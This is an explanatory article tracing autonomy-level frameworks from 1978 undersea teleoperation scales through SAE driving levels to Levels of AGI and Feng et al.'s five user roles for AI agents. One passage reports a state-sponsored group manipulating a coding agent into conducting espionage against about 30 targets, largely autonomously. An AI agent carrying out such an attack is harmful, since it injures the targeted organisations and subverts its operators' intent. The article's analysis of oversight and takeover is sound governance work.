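# Levels of Automation in Autonomy Frameworks for AI Agents

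## The older scales: ten levels, four stages and the levels of driving automation

A level of automation is a position on a scale that ranks how much of a task a machine does instead of a person. The scale runs from the person doing everything, or nearly everything, to the machine working alone. The levels in between are mixed arrangements, such as a computer recommending an action and a person approving it. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, first for undersea vehicles and later for aircraft, control rooms and cars. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and risk managers have built similar scales for AI agents.

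An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, usually through tools. For example, it may run code, query a database or place an order. Some definitions are stricter than others. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which presents a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, describes agentic systems as applications "capable of advanced perception, planning, and action" with a relatively high degree of autonomy. It also uses a checklist from Bommarito and colleagues, in which a system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, receives information from its surroundings and can affect them. A full agentic system also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a stopping condition. A household thermostat meets the three minimal conditions, so a useful definition of an AI agent must also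 mention the AI model.

An autonomy level applies the idea of a level of automation to an AI agent. Each framework defines its levels differently, so "level 3" means very little without the framework's name. Autonomy is what a system's owner has set it up to do without a person, whereas capability is what the system can do. A coding agent that can repair a fault and publish the repair unaided is highly capable, but it has little autonomy if its settings make it wait for approval before every command. A ten-line script that deletes old files every night with nobody watching has little capability but high autonomy.

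Liu and colleagues trace the autonomy levels now used for AI agents back through three older works: a driving automation standard, a model of automation from 2000, and a ten-level scale that two engineers wrote for undersea machines.

### Ten levels for a machine on the seabed

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed what was then known about remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance to work in a place too remote or dangerous to enter. The report covers searching for, recovering and handling objects underwater, with particular attention to how the operator's job changes with the degree of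 automation.

Divers still did much of this work in the 1970s. They could see and handle things better than machines could, but they were reaching the limits of depth, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Remote arms avoided the danger but were slower and less dexterous. Untethered vehicles were harder still to control, because seawater absorbs radio and the signal has to travel as sound. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an operator whose vehicle is 1,500 metres away waits about two seconds to see the result of any movement, and the channel carries too little data for ordinary video. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed a partial remedy for steering, a display that superimposes a prediction on the delayed, infrequently updated picture. In simulation, it gave operators good control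 in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

The more general remedy was to move part of the work into a computer. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do a one-off job on the seabed alone, and failures at depth were expensive. But engineers could build a machine that made its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitored it remotely and occasionally steered or reprogrammed it. They called this supervisory control.

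SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks was developing at the MIT laboratory, shows how this worked in practice. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first guided the arm onto the nut by hand and pressed a button to record the position. He then entered a short program that told the arm to grip with a set force, turn half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance as it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, opened its jaws and began again. Otherwise the nut was free, and the computer returned control to the operator. At any point he could press a stop button or take over the arm at once by pulling on the control stick.

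It is hard to say in one word how automated this task is, because the person chose the job and wrote out the method, while the computer decided after each turn whether the nut needed another. Engineers before 1978 had mostly worked from lists of what people and machines each do better. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, reproduces one in which people are better at inductive reasoning and judgment, and machines at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. Such lists are used in function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. According to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

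Most people know the ten levels in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study in extracting information from text, reproduces in full. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
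2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts without asking, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only when the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and reports only when it determines that a report is due.
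10. The computer decides everything and acts, without regard to the person.

The numbers only rank the levels, and there is no reason to think that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Different steps also change different things. From 2 to 4, the computer does a growing share of the choosing. The only difference between 5 and 6 is that at 6 the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, while at 5 it does not. From 7 to 9, the computer does the same work but the person knows less and less about it.

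The 1978 list differs from the 2000 list at the lower end. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* describes the bottom level of the 1978 list as one where the person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. This suits a teleoperator, where even the most manual operation passes through a machine. In the 2000 list, the person at the bottom level gets no assistance at all. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, summarise the next three levels of the 1978 list: the computer helps with options, then also suggests one, then selects an action that the person may or may not perform. The 1978 list has no level for narrowing the options to a few, so a computer that recommends a single option is at level 3 there but at level 4 in the 2000 list. A citation of "level 4 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale" may therefore refer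 to either list.

Later writers have often treated the versions as one. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, attributes the 2000 wording to Sheridan and Verplank, and calls the scale widely cited but "mind-limiting". PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an article for petroleum engineers, credits the same two authors with a "revised" scale of eight levels, where level 8 is full autonomy. In the 2000 list, a computer at level 8 still reports what it has done if a person asks.

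A more serious kind of drift concerns what people apply the scale to. Each level describes how a single decision is handled, including who generates the options, who picks one, who permits it, what carries it out, and whether the person is told. The nut-removing program doesn't fit at one level because it involves different kinds of decisions. The choice to remove a particular nut is the person's and belongs near the bottom of the scale, while the choice to make one more half-turn belongs at 7 or above. Assigning either level to "SUPERMAN" as a whole wouldn't be exactly wrong, but it would obscure the other kind of decision. The difficulty grows with the length of the job, so it is especially relevant to AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions on one instruction.

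Sheridan has also rejected the common use of the list as a guide to design. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes the criticism that the levels gave no guidance on how to design a system, and replies that the original paper was never meant to give any. Canellas and Haga (2020), in an article on automated vehicles, likewise report him as saying that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, but it leaves designers without help in deciding which level to choose. The model of 2000 addresses that question.

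### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues set out to provide a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. Their main change was to stop treating a task as one lump. They started from a simple picture of how people process information (sensing, perceiving and holding things in working memory, deciding, responding) and matched each step with a function that a machine might perform:

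- acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data;
- analysing it, which includes drawing inferences and making predictions;
- choosing an action from the alternatives;
- carrying the action out.

Each of the four stages of processing has its own level of automation, from low to high, so a system is described by four values instead of the older scale's single number. A system may also raise or lower these levels during operation as the demands on the operator change.

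A collision-warning aid in a car has different levels of automation at different stages. Information acquisition is highly automated, because a radar measures the distance to the car in front and the closing speed many times a second without any effort from the driver. Analysis is also highly automated, because a computer does all of the inference. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and sounds an alarm based on a comparison with a threshold. If the gap is 30 metres and the driver is going 10 metres a second faster than the car in front, the time to collision is 3 seconds. The choice of action stays almost entirely with the driver. The alarm suggests braking, but the driver may swerve instead, or judge that the car ahead is about to turn off. Carrying out the action is wholly manual, because the aid has no connection to the brakes.

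This device has no obvious place on the ten-level list. It neither sets out options nor explicitly recommends one, so it seems to belong at level 1, with the computers that give no help. Yet it does a job that the driver's eyes do badly. The ten levels cover choosing and acting, so they don't show how much of the sensing and analysis the machine does. If the aid were connected to the brakes, its level of choice and action would rise from near the bottom to near the top, even though its radar and calculations stayed the same.

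Parasuraman and colleagues supply two rounds of criteria for questions such as whether the designer ought to make that connection. The first round covers effects on the person: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), complacency, and the loss of skills that the person no longer practises. Experimenters have since tested several of these effects. The second round covers the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and the ease of fitting the new part into the rest of the system.

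For the collision aid, the second round probably matters more. Suppose the radar occasionally mistakes a metal sign for a stationary car. If the system only warns the driver, the error causes brief irritation and perhaps, after a few repetitions, makes the driver less ready to believe the alarm. If it stops the car automatically at motorway speed, the same error may cause a rear-end collision. A given quality of analysis can therefore be good enough for a high level of automation at the analysis stage but not at the action stage. However, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds uses half the available 3 seconds before touching the pedal, a delay a machine would avoid. The criteria show this trade-off but do not determine how many false stops are acceptable for each collision avoided.

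The abstract's claim that the model offers an "objective basis" for such choices therefore looks somewhat too strong. Sheridan, one of the paper's three authors, seems to have come to a similar view. In a later journal debate on levels of automation, reported in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. The GSAW slides point out a related problem with a rule adapted from his earlier work, which tells designers to seek the best mix of human and automatic control as defined by their explicit objectives. Designers often have no explicit objectives. The four-part description is still useful, even to somebody who distrusts the criteria.

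### Driving automation and the takeover problem

The best-known scale today is the one for cars. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published its standard J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times since. The standard returns to a single scale, from 0 to 5, but assigns specific duties to each level.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system fails | Where it works |
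|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

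The table depends on two ideas, the operational design domain and the fallback. The operational design domain is the standard's term for the conditions in which the maker has designed a feature to work, such as types of road, range of speeds, weather, time of day and area of the map. The fallback is who takes over the driving when the system fails or leaves those conditions. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the fallback, and levels 4 and 5 differ only in the operating conditions.

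A level on this scale does not measure how well a car drives or how wide a range of conditions it can handle, though it is often misread that way. A shuttle that runs a single campus loop at walking pace, in dry weather, with nobody aboard able to steer, is at level 4. A feature that steers and brakes on most of a country's motorways while the driver watches is at level 2, though it may well be harder to build. A buyer therefore learns very little from a level without the operating conditions. The seabed engineers had the same idea when they described machines that control themselves for short periods under restricted conditions, but they did not include such conditions in their ten levels.

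Level 3 has attracted the most criticism of the six levels, including a 2019 critique of its definition by Inagaki and Sheridan. At level 2 the driver has to watch the road all the time. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but must be ready to resume driving when the system requests it. The standard therefore relies on the driver as the fallback while excusing them from the monitoring that would prepare them to take over. A driver who has spent twenty minutes on email does not know which lane the car is in, what is coming up behind, or why the system has requested a takeover. Learning this takes time, and a car at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. The driver may also fail to respond at all, however the standard words their duties. A maker can have the car slow down and stop by itself in that case, but the more dependably it does so, the closer the car comes to level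 4.

The MIT laboratory had faced a smaller version of this problem decades earlier. SUPERMAN needed a separate "takeover" state for returning from computer to manual control, because the operator's handle and the remote arm were usually in different positions, and someone had to align them before the operator could safely move anything. In a car, the mismatch is between the road and the driver's understanding of it, which is harder to measure and slower to correct.

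### The driving levels carried over to data agents

J3016 has strongly influenced writing about AI agents. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adopt its six-level structure for agents that manage, prepare and analyse data, for much the same reason that the car industry did. "Self-driving" once covered everything from lane-keeping to robotaxis, and "data agent" now covers both a program that answers one question about a table and a system that runs a whole analysis. Users who cannot tell these apart may trust wrong output or reject correct output, and after a failure it is unclear whether the operator or the vendor should be held responsible.

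Zhu and colleagues separate two activities, orchestrating a pipeline (deciding which steps to take, in what order) and executing it. Given a task, some data and an environment of databases and tools, whoever orchestrates produces the pipeline, and whoever executes turns the pipeline and the data into an output. The levels follow from who does which:

- L0: people orchestrate and execute everything.
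- L1: the agent answers queries. People keep all contact with the data systems and check what the agent produces.
- L2: the agent works directly with databases and tools and adjusts to their feedback, inside a pipeline that people have designed and still manage.
- L3: the agent designs the pipeline itself, for a wide range of tasks, under human supervision.
- L4: supervision ends. The agent monitors the data, finds problems worth investigating and deals with them, while people look on.
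- L5: the agent invents new methods, and no human involvement is necessary.

The distinction between L2 and L3 is the most valuable part of this because it gives readers a definite criterion, who writes the plan. Zhu and colleagues describe the move from L2 to L3 as still under way.

The survey keeps part of the fallback, one of the two ideas behind the driving levels. It states explicitly that responsibility passes from people to the agent as the levels rise, which is the aspect of J3016 it praises most. But its L3 does not match level 3 of the standard, because people at L3 still supervise the agent, as a driver supervises the car at level 2. This avoids the paradox of the inattentive driver, at least on paper. However, a manager who reads "L3, conditional autonomy" with cars in mind will suppose that the agent needs less supervision than the survey's definition requires. The L4 definition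 removes the supervisor and names no person or system to take over after a failure.

The survey's scale does not separately specify operating conditions, such as the kinds of data, job sizes or systems an agent is designed for. Instead, the levels themselves include breadth, with L2 covering "task-specific procedures" and L3 a wide range of tasks. As a result, some agents do not fit a single level. An agent that only retunes the memory settings of one database every night, without supervision, belongs at L2 by its scope but at L4 by its lack of a supervisor. J3016 would avoid this conflict by giving the same arrangement a high level and a narrow domain. The survey's L5 depends on capability, the invention of a new method of analysis, rather than on scope or supervision. An agent might do that and still need a person's approval at every step.

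A fallback is harder to specify for a data agent than for a car. A car with a failing sensor can pull over, and everyone can see that it has. Zhu and colleagues stress that errors in data work spread: the agent misreads how a table is organised, writes a wrong query, and produces a misleading analysis that somebody then acts on. Often nothing signals the error, so there is no moment at which a person could take over. Giving L4 the kind of fallback that level 4 has in the standard would require settling who checks the agent's output, how soon, and how much of its work they can still undo.

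## Levels of AGI: autonomy that capability makes possible

The top level for data agents combines what a system can do with how far people let it work alone. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) put these in separate tables in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. After reviewing nine definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, they proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold and cited the driving standard J3016 as a precedent.

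"Levels of AGI" counts a system as AGI if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it, to keep legal and social obstacles out of the measurement. The capability table therefore covers only what a system can do, while the autonomy table covers how people use it.

### The capability table

The rows rank systems by performance, and the columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones. The examples date from 2023.

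| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Does not apply | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
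| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To be competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. A general system has to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so put them at level 1 overall. This rating covers only the models available at the time.

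*Levels of AGI* suggests that "most" tasks means a very high percentage, short of 100, but it sets no figure and supplies no benchmark. Two people who disagree about whether a model has reached level 2 therefore have no agreed way to settle it. The comparison group is also not always consistent. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but that level requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which is a much harder test.

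### The autonomy table

The autonomy table has its own six levels. For each level, the table lists the capability levels that "unlock" it and examples of the risks it introduces.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Capability that unlocks it | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed | Only those that exist already |
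| 1, tool | The person controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Checking grammar; translating a sign | Possible: emerging narrow. Likely: competent narrow | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2, consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents; generating code | Possible: competent narrow. Likely: expert narrow or emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
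| 3, collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program; socialising with an AI character | Possible: emerging AGI. Likely: expert narrow or competent AGI | Treating the AI as human; rapid societal change |
| 4, expert | The AI drives the interaction, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: exceptional narrow. Likely: expert AGI | Mass labour displacement; society-wide ennui; decline of human exceptionalism |
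| 5, agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants that work alone ("not yet unlocked") | Likely: exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

"Possible" and "likely" are forecasts of whether people will successfully deploy and adopt AI at a given level of autonomy. "Unlocking" a level therefore means that it is expected to work well, and people can still give a system more autonomy than its capability unlocks. The table implies only that high autonomy will probably work poorly for a system with little capability.

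People don't have to use all the autonomy that a capability makes possible. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a future in which cars that can drive themselves anywhere are common. Learners and driving examiners would still need cars with no automation. Some people would drive for pleasure, and others would have to drive when bad weather made the sensors unreliable. Similarly, a company might build an AGI and never let it work alone, or might give it different levels of autonomy for different jobs.

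A narrow system generally needs a higher performance level than a general one to unlock the same autonomy. An expert narrow system is likely to work as a consultant, but so is an emerging (level 1) AGI, because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. A language model at level 1 overall may summarise documents at level 2 or 3, which is the level that matters to someone who wants summaries. The autonomy a system can have seems to depend mostly on its performance at the particular task, and its overall level is a rough guide to that performance.

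Some developers have since described this kind of unevenness in their own work. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, the core contributors rated how autonomously AI carried out each part of the model's development, using a separate scale from L1 to L5. Experimentation and deployment reached L4, where the AI plans and iterates within objectives that people set, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms was rated L2 and never exceeded L3. The exact ratings deserve little weight because they are developers' opinions of their own workflow, but the gap between tasks is wide enough that a single rating for the whole project would be fairly uninformative.

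Task performance may not be enough at the higher levels. Morris and colleagues suggest that collaborators, experts and agents may only work well if they also have metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help and modelling what the person thinks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision that need not be tightly coupled with capability. Both groups leave the choice of autonomy level to people, so they disagree less than they seem to, though Morris and colleagues also predict which choices will succeed.

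### One chess program in both tables

The capability table places the chess program Stockfish at level 5, superhuman, in the narrow column. This level describes how well it plays compared with people, and doesn't depend on how anyone uses the program.

The autonomy table classifies a chess program by the part it plays in a person's chess, so the same program, at the same strength, can be at any level. If a tournament player may not consult it, it is at level 0. If she runs it after the game to flag her blunders, it is a tool. If she asks for its evaluation of a hard position and then chooses her own move, it is a consultant. Regular training against it is the standard example of collaboration. If she sits at the board and plays whatever move it gives her, it is an expert, because it drives the game and she performs a sub-task. If she connects it to a chess server, where it accepts challenges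 and plays them without her, it is fully autonomous.

The last case, a chess program, doesn't fit the unlocking column, which lists only exceptional AGI and superintelligence for autonomy level 5. Self-driving cars raise the same problem, since Morris and colleagues expect that a car able to drive itself anywhere would be a narrow AI at capability level 4 or 5. They may mean more by "agent" than a system that works without a person. They explain that the definition of autonomy level 5 implicitly includes acting in an aligned way (roughly, as people intend) and knowing when to consult people.

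This reintroduces a condition about the system's abilities and behaviour into a table that was supposed to describe its use. It is also hard to reconcile with the risk column, which lists misalignment at level 5 even though a system that meets the definition is already aligned. The column probably refers to systems that people run as if they met the definition when they do not.

The table contains a similar slip in using protein folding as an example of an AI that drives the interaction. AlphaFold is rated superhuman for capability because it predicts a protein's structure better than the best scientists can. But a biologist who submits a sequence and gets a structure back is using it for one task, which looks like the consultant level or even the tool level. Some larger research system might drive the interaction, but accurate predictions alone don't imply that level of autonomy.

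### What the scheme takes from human-factors research

"Levels of AGI" cites a conference version of the 1978 work on undersea teleoperators, the four-stage model of 2000, a 2005 review by Sheridan and Parasuraman, the 2021 edition of J3016, and Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. It takes from J3016 the idea that a shared set of levels makes it easier to discuss progress and policy. Shneiderman argues that a system can combine high automation with high human control, which Morris and colleagues describe as compatible with their view.

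*Levels of AGI* calls Sheridan's line of work "computer-centric" because that work asks how much control a designer hands over to computers. The paper's own levels are meant to describe styles of interaction between people and AI. This contrast seems overdrawn. The 2000 list also has steps that change only the interaction, such as the one from approval to veto, and the names of the newer levels describe the AI's role. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of ways to define and measure agents, accordingly classify the scheme as centred on the agent's role, not the user's.

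Levels of AGI omits much of the detail in older frameworks, including whether the computer waits for approval and whether it reports what it has done. For example, "AI drives interaction" covers both an agent that stops before every payment and one that pays forty invoices and reports them afterwards, a difference that matters to anyone responsible for the money. The scheme also doesn't use the four stages of processing, although the paper cites the 2000 model that introduced them. It leaves out J3016's fallback and operating conditions, apart from a remark that autonomy may vary with circumstances. The risk column cites no studies, though the 2000 model had already named complacency and the loss of skills as effects that designers should assess.

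### Do the risks stay at their levels?

The table puts de-skilling at the tool level and over-trust at the consultant level. A quick reader could conclude that more autonomous systems no longer carry either risk. Lassiter and Bent summarise the table in roughly this way, listing over-reliance as the risk for people who use level 1 systems, manipulation for level 2, and parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments to an AI character) for level 3.

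The column heading, however, is "Example Risks Introduced". A risk introduced at one level may well persist at the next, and nothing in the text rules this out. Morris and colleagues do say that some risks recede, but their example is that reaching expert AGI, a level of capability, would probably alleviate the risk of incorrect task execution. They don't say which risks recede as autonomy rises. They also give over-reliance as an example of de-skilling at level 1 and list over-trust at level 2, so nearly the same problem appears at two levels.

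De-skilling should, if anything, get worse as autonomy rises. Someone who uses a spelling checker gets less practice at spelling, but someone who hands over a whole report also gets less practice at weighing evidence and constructing an argument, which are the skills needed to check the result. De-skilling probably does the most harm when the AI does nearly all of the work but a person has to take over if it fails, as with the inattentive driver at level 3 of J3016. If nobody will ever need to take over, the loss of skill may be regrettable but not dangerous.

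Some evidence supports placing over-trust at the consultant level. Liu and colleagues cite a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with AI assistance wrote significantly less secure code but believed it to be more secure, and code generation is one of the table's examples of a consultant. But the study compared people with and without assistance and did not vary the assistant's autonomy, so it doesn't show that over-trust is limited to this level. Coding assistants have since developed from suggesting lines to editing files and running tests by themselves. A developer who trusts an unattended agent may never see a mistake that they would have had a chance to read in a suggestion.

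Users of agents also misjudge their own role. Shome and colleagues (2026), as reported by Lassiter and Bent, found that some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some also hesitated to issue prompts because they could not tell how much the agent would do. The first problem resembles over-trust, and the second is closer to too little trust, which the table does not list at any level.

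The top of the table has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues recount that in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets, and that the agent had carried out 80 to 90% of the attack autonomously. This case supports Morris and colleagues' expectation that human misuse will be the main source of risk below the level of expert AGI. But their risk column has no general entry for misuse, and a column organized only by level of autonomy could not easily include one.

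Morris and colleagues say that the combination of capability and autonomy matters, but their table lists risks only for autonomy levels paired with the capability that suits them. It would probably be better to list risks for other combinations too, because the worrying case is often a mismatch. For example, someone might set up a system with emerging capability to run as an agent, and over-trust is one of the most likely reasons for doing so.

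### Criticisms and revisions

The name of level 5, "agent", causes a more basic confusion. In a note on the autonomy levels, Lassiter and Bent point out that this use of the word differs from the historical one and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A coding agent that waits for approval before each command is an AI agent in the ordinary sense, but on this scale it would be a collaborator or a consultant. A company that announces an "agent" has therefore not claimed level 5, and a reader who assumes it has will overestimate how independently the software works.

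The compendium also reports an objection from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) that the capability table has only two values for generality, narrow and general. The paper proposes five, from a single specialty, through a family of related tasks such as board games, up to every human cognitive task. The objection is a good one, because the 2023 table classes both Stockfish, which plays only chess, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, as superhuman narrow systems. But the compendium misdescribes the table when it presents the performance levels as degrees of generality. The percentiles measure how well a system does a task, and the columns record how many kinds of task it can do.

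*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the autonomy levels describe people's deployment choices rather than a system's intrinsic capacity for self-direction. This is accurate, but hardly a defect in a table about how people choose to use AI. The criticism does reveal a gap, since neither table covers what a system tends to do without being told to.

Google DeepMind has revised the capability side twice, once slightly and once substantially. In September 2025, Morris and colleagues posted a fifth version of the paper, which renamed capability level 4 from "virtuoso" to "exceptional". The accompanying note lists only that change and a small one to the title. This version still includes the 2023 placements of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, and still describes autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

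The larger change came in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2023 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls the original levels a first step and proposes a way to measure what they left undefined. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and metacognition, and would test each with several tasks kept private so that no system could have trained on them. Each system would receive a profile of ten scores instead of one level. The paper would compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 table used people who already had the skill. On a task that few adults have learned, the same performance could earn a much higher percentile against the new group.

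Burnell and colleagues propose testing whole systems, including built-in tools, and warn that cognitive tests do not replace trials of the actual work a system is deployed to do. This caution is useful for anyone who hopes to infer a safe level of autonomy from a capability score. They also find large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition and social cognition, which include knowing when to ask for help and understanding what a user wants. The 2023 paper suggests that a collaborator, expert or agent may need these abilities.

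## Five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer

In July 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang. The paper describes five roles for the user, whereas the autonomy table in *Levels of AGI* describes the AI system's role. The user roles run from an operator, who directs everything the agent does, to an observer, who can only watch it or shut it down. Several later risk frameworks, including the one by Liu and colleagues, have adopted these roles.

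### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. The user is the person or other AI agent that issues the initial request.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. "Intention" here loosely means whatever prompts an action. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency but less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

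A developer can therefore restrict an agent either by removing tools or by making it involve the user more. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns software for regulated settings, rates autonomy and agency on separate five-level scales. It treats reversibility as a matter of agency, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the effort or money needed to reverse it. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a mistaken payment easier to recover.

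Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's autonomy can vary separately from its capability, though they accept that capability may influence autonomy. With the model, tools and environment all fixed, a developer can still choose how much the user takes part, so autonomy is a design decision.

### One request at five levels

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates all five levels with a single agent that can browse the web, operate a graphical interface, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user asks it to help work out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

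| Level and role | Who plans | Who can take over | Control the user keeps | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User | User is in charge throughout | Calls on the agent, or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Both | User, at any point; control can also pass back to the agent | Edits the plan and the agent's work directly | OpenAI's Operator |
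| L3, consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | User may have no means of taking over | Pauses the agent, comments, asks for changes | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | Agent | No provision for takeover | Approves or rejects; sets conditions for approval | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | Agent | Nobody | Reads activity logs; has an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

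At L1, the user breaks the request into parts herself. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report if she asks, looks for literature on a concept she has highlighted, and offers code completions when she starts to chart a dataset. It may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves the planning to her, along with judgements such as which data sources to trust.

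At L2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. For example, a researcher might have the agent read and summarise reports while she handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself. They work in parallel and may put their findings in a shared document. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells her, and she decides that it can skip the article. If it keeps repeating the same search or invents references, she can take over its part of the work.

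At L3, the agent plans a literature review, a closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions and a search for data to answer them. The user asks to see the questions before it considers any data, and it rewrites the plan. While it works, it asks her which areas deserve more attention and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it or have it redo a step, but she can't freely edit its output.

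At L4, the user specifies in advance which actions need her approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows her its plan only to inform her. It chooses the sources and datasets itself, and skips articles it cannot open. When an analysis tool requires an access key, it asks her for one, and if she has none, it changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm that a casual, bullet-pointed document will do.

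At L5, the agent does all of this alone, revises its plan when it meets obstacles, and delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can follow its progress in the logs, but she can only intervene by shutting it down.

The boundary between L2 and L3 is the easiest to apply, because anyone can check whether the interface lets the user take over and edit. The boundary between L3 and L4 depends on what the agent asks. When writing a report, an L3 agent would ask the user what she needs from it, whereas an L4 agent picks a format, such as bullet points, and asks her only to confirm it. But an L4 agent is defined as involving the user only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential, and the choice of bullet points meets neither condition. If she rejects the format, the agent offers her a list of others, which is close to consulting her. Two people could therefore reasonably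 put this agent at different levels.

Feng and colleagues recommend different levels for different uses and don't treat a higher level as better. They recommend L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and L2 for people who want to learn a skill as they work. L4 suits jobs with many low-stakes decisions. They suspect that the risks of L5 outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody intervenes. They make exceptions for agents confined to a closed environment, such as a simulation, and for material so complex that the user's interventions would make the result worse.

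A low autonomy level doesn't guarantee human oversight, because the user may be another AI agent. For example, an L5 chatbot might send a question to an L1 medical agent. The medical agent acts only on its operator's instructions, but its operator is the chatbot.

### Products that span several levels

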